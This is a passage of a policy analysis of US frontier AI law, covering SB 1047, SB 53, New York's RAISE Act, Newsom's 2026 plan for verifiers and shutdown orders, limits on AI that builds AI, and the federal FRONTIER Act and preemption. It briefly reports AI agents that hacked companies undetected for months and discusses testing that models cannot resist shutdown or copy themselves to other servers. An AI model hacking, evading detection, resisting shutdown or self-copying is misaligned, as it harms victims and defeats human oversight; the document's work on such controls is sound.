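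A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and turning off every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer had to describe in its protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown. It also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a power company relied on the model.

SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." The main critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed with little human oversight. SB 53 lists similar harms, but mostly to determine what companies have to write about.

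A developer did not need state approval to release a model. The developer judged the risk first, and the attorney general could sue if it had judged badly. A court would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of other companies. An early version of the bill would have created a Division of Frontier Models to oversee the process, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, but legislators dropped the division. The "unreasonable risk" test could adapt as the technology changed, but a developer couldn't be sure in advance that a court would agree with its judgment.

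The bill also covered companies that rent out computing power, which SB 53 does not. It applied to computing clusters able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run at the 10^26 threshold takes:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The operator of a computing cluster had to check the identity and purpose of any customer who wanted enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator also had to be able to cut the customer off, so it could stop a dangerous training run even if the developer refused to.

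If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek fines and damages. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to customers.

### New York's rule against unsafe releases

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was narrower. It did not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it put no duties on computing clusters. But it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for development and testing.

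The March 2026 rewrite removed this rule, along with a duty to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the company releases the model anyway with an accurate transparency report. The attorney general could have asked a court to block the release under the June 2025 text, but the final act makes the release illegal only if it violates the company's own framework.

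The original text seems to have been in force for about a week. During that time, New York had the country's only ban on unsafe releases of frontier models, though nobody is known to have used it.

### Why the strict bills failed, and what changed

Both bills had enough support in the legislature but failed because a governor objected. In 2024 it was also easy to call the danger hypothetical. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 1047 as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

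After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to an expert group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group warned in 2025 that the chance to set effective rules might not last, but the law that followed, SB 53, was about transparency.

Newsom changed course after the hacking incidents of 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. It also cites calls from within the industry for slower development and stricter rules. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. CalMatters reported that several industry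 leaders then endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

The companies' new position probably contributed a great deal to the change. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in October 2026 it told Newsom that it supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside AI companies. Public opinion explains less of the change. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that about three-quarters of Californians already wanted mandatory safety testing before the recent incidents.

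Newsom also has political reasons to act. He is likely to run for president and has contrasted his plan with President Trump's reliance on the companies. He leaves office in January, so his successor will have to negotiate the details and sign the bills.

### The November 2026 plan

Newsom's order gave state agencies two months to study four changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers
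- having those organizations verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident

In response, the Government Operations Agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The document went beyond the order's four questions. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists safety standards set by the state and the authority to limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

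| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | November 2026 plan | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Yearly audit | None | Testing throughout development | None |
| Rule on release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | State safety standards | Transparency report |
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required | Required and independently tested | Not required |
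| Power to stop a model | Court order | Court order | State order, with court review | None |
| AI-driven research | No special rule | No special rule | Disclosure and a possible cap | No special rule |

### State standards and outside testing

The proposed standards would change SB 53 the most. Companies currently choose their own safety levels, but under the plan the state would set a minimum. Independent organizations would test models during training, before release and afterward. A verifier in California could compare a model with the state's minimum, whereas an auditor in Illinois has to accept the company's own threshold, even if it is weak.

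Writing those standards will be difficult. A rule against helping people make biological weapons, for example, needs a test, a passing score and a definition of help, since textbooks also provide some. The plan would draw on national and international standards, which may settle some of this. Legislators will also have to decide which companies are covered. Newsom's office refers to "all AI companies," but in his order he asked about large frontier developers. Putting a small chatbot company through years of testing for catastrophic risk would make little sense.

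California has no licensed verifiers yet. Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the application procedures and criteria, so if a law required testing before then, nobody would be approved to do it.

Verifiers also depend on the companies they examine. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, provided by OpenAI, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reported.

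The plan would let California revoke the licenses of verifiers that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials might assign verifiers to companies. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had proposed that developers pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly. California should both assign verifiers and create the fund, because assigned auditors and a central fund were two of the three changes in the experiment that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

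### Emergency shutdown orders

*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes a California plan under which developers would have to prepare and test ways to contain their models, and the state could order a shutdown if a company failed to act. Companies would arrange with cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to a model. Independent experts would regularly check that the model could not resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

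The state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain a grave danger, such as a threat to lives or a major cyberattack. The state's order would stay in force while a court considered the company's challenge.

Anthropic prefers to involve a court before a restriction takes effect. Under its proposal, evaluators would report a dangerous model to the attorney general, who could ask a judge to pause the model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI did not endorse such orders. Going to court first protects a company from a mistaken order, but even an emergency hearing could take a day, and a cyberattack can spread in hours. A reasonable compromise would let the state's order take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge extended it.

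**What would justify an order?** Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that authorizing a shutdown is easy compared with deciding what evidence should trigger one. In principle, an order is worth its cost when:

p × H × r > C

Here p is the probability of a catastrophe without the order, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, r is the share of that harm the order would prevent, and C is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose turning off a popular model for a day costs $200 million, the catastrophe would do $10 billion in harm, and a shutdown would prevent all of it. The order is then justified if the probability is above 2 percent. If the shutdown would prevent only half the harm, the probability has to be above 4 percent.

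Turning off a single agent might cost only $1 million. If that would prevent the same catastrophe, a 0.01 percent chance of the catastrophe is enough to justify the shutdown. This supports Anthropic's view that the law should also provide for narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. It also suggests that officials should not have to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

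But nobody can estimate p precisely in an emergency, so a workable law would list events that officials can observe, such as a company's agents attacking a hospital or a company being unable to account for every running copy of its model.

The power would probably have made no difference in the Hugging Face incident. California did not know about the attack while it was happening, and OpenAI did not refuse to stop it. Regular outside tests of OpenAI's containment would have been more likely to prevent it.

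A shutdown order could reach any copy of a model that the developer controls, including one on rented servers in another state, because the developer can turn it off from anywhere. With cloud providers' help, the order might also reach a copy that the developer has lost control of, if someone can find it.

A developer could not fully shut down a model whose weights anyone can download, because it has no way to turn off other people's copies. SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting a full shutdown to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. According to Al Bayan, the November report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable, and treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

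For open-weight models, the state therefore has to act before release, through its standards and tests. That would still not affect models from foreign developers who ignore California law. Stolen weights are a similar problem, which is a good argument for SB 1047's requirement that companies secure a model before training it.

A kill switch also has to work when someone uses it. Testing one on a model with hundreds of millions of users would be disruptive, but a company could test it on one data center at a time, or on an internal model. Anthropic warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort. That criticism is fair for a kill switch alone, but less fair for a plan that also includes testing and monitoring.

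### Limits on AI that builds AI

California's plan would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The fear is that each model could build a stronger one before people understood the last. Wiblin argues that this might become possible by the summer of 2027 and could make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. SB 53 requires a company to tell the state about such research only if it comes up in an assessment of risks from internal use.

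The plan would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would let the state cap that amount. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a ban on recursive self-improvement. Newsom's office describes it only as a power to set a cap, which the state might never use.

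A cap would need a better definition than "without human input," since a company could avoid it by having an engineer approve each step. Limiting the share of computing power that AI agents use would close this loophole, but the rule would have to specify whether the experiments they start also count. Suppose agents use 2 percent of a company's computing power to plan research and write code, and their experiments use another 30 percent. Under a 5 percent cap, the company complies if only the agents' own use counts, but is well over the limit, at 32 percent, if the experiments are included.

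The experiments should probably count, because they are a large part of the research. But then the state has to decide how to treat an experiment that an agent proposed and a person approved, or one that a person designed and an agent ran. Employees at AI companies now use AI for much of their coding, so many projects will fall in between.

Companies could supply much of the data. They already have to track which jobs run on their chips, and OpenAI has published a similar figure for its monitoring. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses but often not what the customer uses them for. Only a verifier inside the company could compare a sample of jobs with their labels, and that verifier would need enough technical skill to notice research labeled as product testing.

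Even an accurately measured cap would become less restrictive over time, because better models can do more research with the same computing power. The state would have to keep lowering it, ideally based on what the models can do. Mandatory disclosure is much closer to being workable. It would show how much of this research companies already do, which legislators need to know to choose a sensible cap.

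### Turning the plan into law

As of December 5, 2026, the plan is only a set of recommendations, and the legislature has not yet returned to take it up. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to work with legislators on "real shutdown authority." Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group whose work led to SB 53, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. The favorable reactions in Newsroom America come from the governor's press releases, so they are weak evidence of how much opposition a bill will face.

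California voters can also make law by ballot initiative. The Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a proposed initiative on AI companies, number 25-0034, but it does not seem to have reached the ballot. Initiatives are a poor way to regulate frontier models because the legislature generally can't amend a voter-approved initiative unless the initiative allows it.

The limits on AI-driven research could come too late. Wiblin thinks they have to be in place within three to nine months, but an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. A bill can take effect as soon as the governor signs it if two-thirds of each chamber agree, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Faster legislation would bring disclosure and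 shutdown rules sooner, but mandatory testing would still have to wait for licensed verifiers.

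## Federal law, federal bills and the power of states to act

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety plan, report an incident or hire an auditor. The Trump administration relies on voluntary testing and company promises. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter than SB 53 in most respects, but as introduced it would also stop states from enforcing much of what they have already passed.

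### What the federal government asks for now

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. A law firm's alert, Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other "trusted partners," who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the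 government no power to approve or block a release.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. Its tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm expects the new program to build on those tests.

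The White House finished its testing framework in August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). But CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what the companies agreed to do.

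On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee everyone involved. Trump called it morally binding. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

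California could enforce parts of the accord. If a company repeats its accord promises in the frontier AI framework it publishes under SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue when it breaks them. Careful company lawyers will probably advise leaving those promises out of the framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Much of its text closely follows the state laws, including the 10^26 threshold, most of the definition of catastrophic risk and nearly all of Illinois's audit section.

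| | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |
| Content of frameworks | Ten topics, no minimum standard | Same | Nine topics, plus federal minimum requirements |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Same | Always reportable |
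| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside review | None | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit; the higher tier also needs a safety assessment at least every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill defines a large developer by its AI spending as well as its revenue. A startup with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws. A conglomerate with $50 billion in yearly revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI would be one under the state laws but not under the bill, because its three-year spending is only $900 million. The bill's approach fits the risk better. But a laboratory that has spent billions and sold nothing would still avoid the heavier duties,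 because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. Raising them makes sense for keeping ordinary models out as computing gets cheaper, but it does not address Newsom's objection that a small model might be dangerous.

**Disclosure.** The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. These could force companies to make the precise promises that SB 53 lets them avoid. Because of a drafting problem, however, a company that ignored the regulations could argue that it owed no fine. The penalties apply to violations of section 4, which lists what a framework must contain but doesn't mention the minimum requirements in section 3.

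The bill is weaker than California's SB 53 in one respect. It penalizes developers for false statements only in certain documents they publish or file, such as transparency reports and disclosure statements. It penalizes a false statement in a transparency report only if the developer made it knowingly. A misleading blog post about catastrophic risk would violate SB 53 but not this bill.

The bill removes the requirement that someone be hurt before a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a reportable incident. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," so the term might also cover an agent that briefly ignores an instruction. The under secretary would need to explain which cases count.

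The yearly compliance audit is similar to Illinois's, but the auditor may also interview staff and examine systems. Developers in the higher tier would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, not just whether they followed their own plans.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Roughly, a model passes if:

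B > p × H

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a $100 million safeguard would halve the probability. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, far more than it costs, but the model passes without it. A better test would require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost.

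An unfavorable assessment would not by itself stop a release. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The under secretary's rules might make some corrections mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

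The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the secretary makes a new finding. Courts generally could not review a provisional order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the government restrict models as well as require disclosure, and in this respect it is closer to California's November plan than to SB 53.

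The bill would penalize each day of a continuing violation separately, whereas Illinois left open whether days count separately. A company that ran a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard could owe $100 million. The bill would also allow fines against smaller frontier developers, which the state laws do not. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue, but the US attorney general could take over their cases.

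Neither the bill nor SB 53 has an expiry date. The omission matters more for the bill, because a permanent federal law can permanently block the states from acting. The bill also lacks whistleblower protections.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

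### From a ceiling to a floor

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state rules on subjects it has the power to regulate. It can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which overrides them.

Obernolte and Trahan's first proposal, a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them, for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named California's AB 2013, on training data, among the laws the draft would displace. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan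 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The July bill has a narrower clause with no time limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to material from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, because it left alone state rules on child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

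The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it could mean obligations beyond those in the federal act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors intended something like the second meaning. But courts start with the text of a law, and companies and states would probably litigate over this word for years.

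On the sponsors' reading, the clause would also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. Preemption would start immediately, while Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the federal audit market would take years to set up. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework and incident rules from that day. The federal reporting system would not have to exist until August 28, 2027, and companies would not need federal frameworks until March 1, 2028. Developers in the higher tier would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first one was licensed. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement begins.

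The bill would leave states some powers. It preserves the general laws that Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on. None of the three areas covers whistleblower protections, a plain ban on unsafe releases or a state power to order a shutdown. California would lose SB 53's mild disclosure rules but might keep the strictest parts of Newsom's November plan. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal system of emergency orders, and a court might agree.

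Trahan changed course after the midterm elections. On November 19 she released an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption," which would let state laws more protective than the federal act survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on, and that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI that helps build new models. She has not released the full text.

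### Would the Illinois audit survive?

The July clause would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement. The bill lists outside audits of a developer's compliance as one of the three areas closed to the states, so Illinois could not enforce the requirement unless a court read "new" as covering only later laws. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, developers would owe a similar federal audit from March 1, 2028, two months after the Illinois duty is due to start. Illinois would lose some coverage, because its auditors also check transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements, while the federal audit covers only compliance with the framework. The conglomerate that spends $300 million a year on AI would not need an audit.

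Under a federal floor, whether the Illinois audit requirement survives depends on how Congress defines "more protective." The Illinois audit covers more duties, but the federal one gives auditors access to staff and systems. If courts compare the laws duty by duty, the extra Illinois checks survive. If they compare the two audit programs as a whole, a developer could argue that the federal audit is stricter because it assesses safety, and that it should therefore preempt the Illinois audit. The final text should specify a duty-by-duty comparison. A developer could then hire one auditor to do the federal audit and the additional Illinois checks.

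### Attempts to stop the states without a new standard

Earlier proposals would have blocked state laws without putting much in their place. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. An attempt to add preemption to that year's defense bill also failed.

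Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law, as Butler (2025) notes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

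The order has had some effect by putting pressure on states. The Justice Department joined the litigation over Colorado's broader AI law, and the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

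Utah shows how effective pressure can be even without legal power behind it. Republican Representative Doug Fiefia's House Bill 286 used the 10^26 threshold and placed its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies would have had to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for popular chatbots. Companies would have had 15 days to report safety incidents, and whistleblowers could have sued. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

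On February 12, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it considered the bill "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the next session. The letter is the most likely reason for the withdrawal, since Utah's Republican legislators had little to gain from a fight with a Republican president. Fiefia still won his Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5 to 30.5 percent.

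### Do the state laws conflict?

The usual argument for waiting for Congress is that companies can't follow a patchwork of state rules. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do differ, but a company can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each duty:

- **Incident deadlines.** A report within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.
- **When the deadline starts.** A company that counts from the first reasonable belief that an incident occurred will be on time everywhere.
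- **Sharing a model for research.** California may treat this as deployment even where Illinois does not. The company can publish a transparency report anyway.
- **Internal-use summaries.** A quarterly schedule avoids having to ask any state for a different one.
- **Extra duties.** Illinois's audit and machine-readable summaries, and the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, add work without contradicting anything in California's law.

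None of these differences forces a company to break one state's law to obey another's. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave a better example of a conflict, though from a different area of law. As Keith reports, some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict collecting or keeping the information needed to do it.

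Having separate state laws creates two real problems. The three states can each punish the same broken promise, so a first violation could cost $3 million instead of $1 million. The laws could also become less alike, especially because New York's office can write rules and California may adopt much of Newsom's plan. If California required its own licensed verifiers and Illinois did not accept their work, a developer would have to pay for two overlapping reviews. That is a good reason for the states to recognize each other's audits, but not much of a reason to have no audits.

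### Accepting federal compliance instead

The California and Illinois laws already include ways to avoid some duplication with federal rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated federal rules doesn't have to report to California as well, but if it breaks those rules, it also violates SB 53. This option covers only incident reporting, so the developer still needs a framework that satisfies California.

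Illinois's clause is broader because it can replace compliance with the state act, but the federal standard must include independent audits.

The administration's current program probably does not qualify in either state. It tests models for hacking ability, and nothing public suggests that it has equivalent incident reporting rules. The accord calls for outside audits, but it is voluntary and carries no penalties. The FRONTIER Act would be a strong candidate in both states. If Congress passed it with a floor, a developer could send one set of incident reports to the federal government and have one main audit. These clauses therefore remove much of the duplication that preemption is meant to prevent, while keeping the state rules in place until a real federal substitute exists.

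### The case for national rules

The federal government knows more about the dangers than the states do. The NSA can test a model's hacking ability against classified information about real weaknesses in American networks, and CAISI has experts in weapons risks. An emergency management agency in Illinois will never have that information or expertise. The federal government can also work with other countries if a model escapes to servers abroad.

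A company trains a frontier model once and releases it everywhere, so California's rules also affect people in Texas, who can't vote for California's legislators. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) argues for a uniform standard on transparency, audits and reporting. Even Fiefia thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety.

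Schruers argues that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses. This argument is less convincing for frontier laws than for AI laws in general. Few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the laws mainly require those that do to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents.

These are good arguments for a federal law, but they don't show that states should do nothing until one passes. The NSA's expertise can't protect anyone from a developer that declines to take part, and if a national market has no binding national rules, companies decide for themselves.

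### The case for the states

Congress has been slow even when members of both parties agree. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills. House committees approved many of them over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the floor, and the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow," according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

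The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need some Republican votes. They will also need the signature of a president who says AI companies should police themselves. A strong federal law in 2027 is possible, and more likely than it was a year ago, but a state that waited for one would be relying on all of these steps succeeding.

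State laws have also made a federal law easier to write by giving Congress provisions to draw on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft already incorporated many of the states' provisions, and the July bill included the Illinois audit provision almost unchanged.

In regulating frontier AI, states are only partly the "laboratories of democracy" that supporters such as Butler call them. In a good experiment, some companies would face audits and others would not, but the same few developers operate in every state and will probably use one framework for all of them. Nobody will be able to compare the safety of models in Illinois with that of models in California. States can still find out whether qualified auditors exist, whether incident reports are useful and which definitions fail. California learned from the Hugging Face attack that one of its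 definitions fails, and the federal bill introduced that same week has a better one.

The claim that states should leave frontier AI to Congress is weak as long as Congress has passed nothing, because Congress can replace state laws whenever it has something better, and companies will have lost little by complying in the meantime. The claim is stronger for state shutdown orders and limits on training, where a mistake by one state could affect the whole country and federal agencies know much more than states do. If Congress gives a federal official workable emergency powers, states should probably leave most such decisions to that official.

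### State rules and interstate commerce

The Constitution limits what states can do even without a new federal law. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very cramped conditions, even if they were raised in another state. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so the law mainly changed how farmers elsewhere kept their animals. The producers argued that a state law that has such effects in other states is almost always invalid. All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected that argument, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the case by five votes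 to four.

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which rejected a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to California's pork law, is very helpful to the states. The frontier AI laws change how companies behave nationwide, but so did the pork law. The AI laws also mostly treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike, and many of the developers that California's SB 53 regulates are Californian.

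The one weak spot in New York's law is its exemption for academic research, which covers accredited colleges in New York. A university in Massachusetts that did the same work with a model available in New York might not qualify, and courts are very suspicious of laws that favor local institutions. The problem is small because few universities can afford to train a frontier model, and legislators could fix it by exempting universities everywhere.

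Six justices in *Ross* kept an older limit on state laws, though the justices disagreed about how to apply it to the pork law. Under that test, a law that treats everyone equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Requirements to publish a framework and report incidents should pass easily, since the cost is small for companies of this size and the harm the laws address could be enormous.

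California's proposed cap on computing power for AI research would be harder to defend. If California applied the cap to a company that is based in Washington State, trains a model in Texas, uses it only internally and has no customers in California, it would be directly regulating activity that happened entirely elsewhere. The pork law applied only to meat sold in California. A state that wants to restrict training should therefore tie the rule to companies that develop or offer models within its borders, as New York's law does.

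Congress can authorize states to burden interstate commerce, so it can prevent dormant Commerce Clause challenges to state laws. If Trahan's bill explicitly allows stricter state laws, it will protect them from most of these challenges as well as from preemption.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to disclosure laws. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have free speech rights too.

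Courts are most lenient when a state makes a business disclose facts about its own products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The Supreme Court applied this standard narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against the notices California required at pregnancy centers. If the standard doesn't apply, the state usually has to show a much closer fit between the disclosure and an important goal.

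Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California involved laws more like SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The judges thought both laws probably forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

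A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a matter of opinion and the law requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments. Keeping a report confidential might not defeat the argument, since the law in *NetChoice* required companies to give their assessments to the state, not to publish them.

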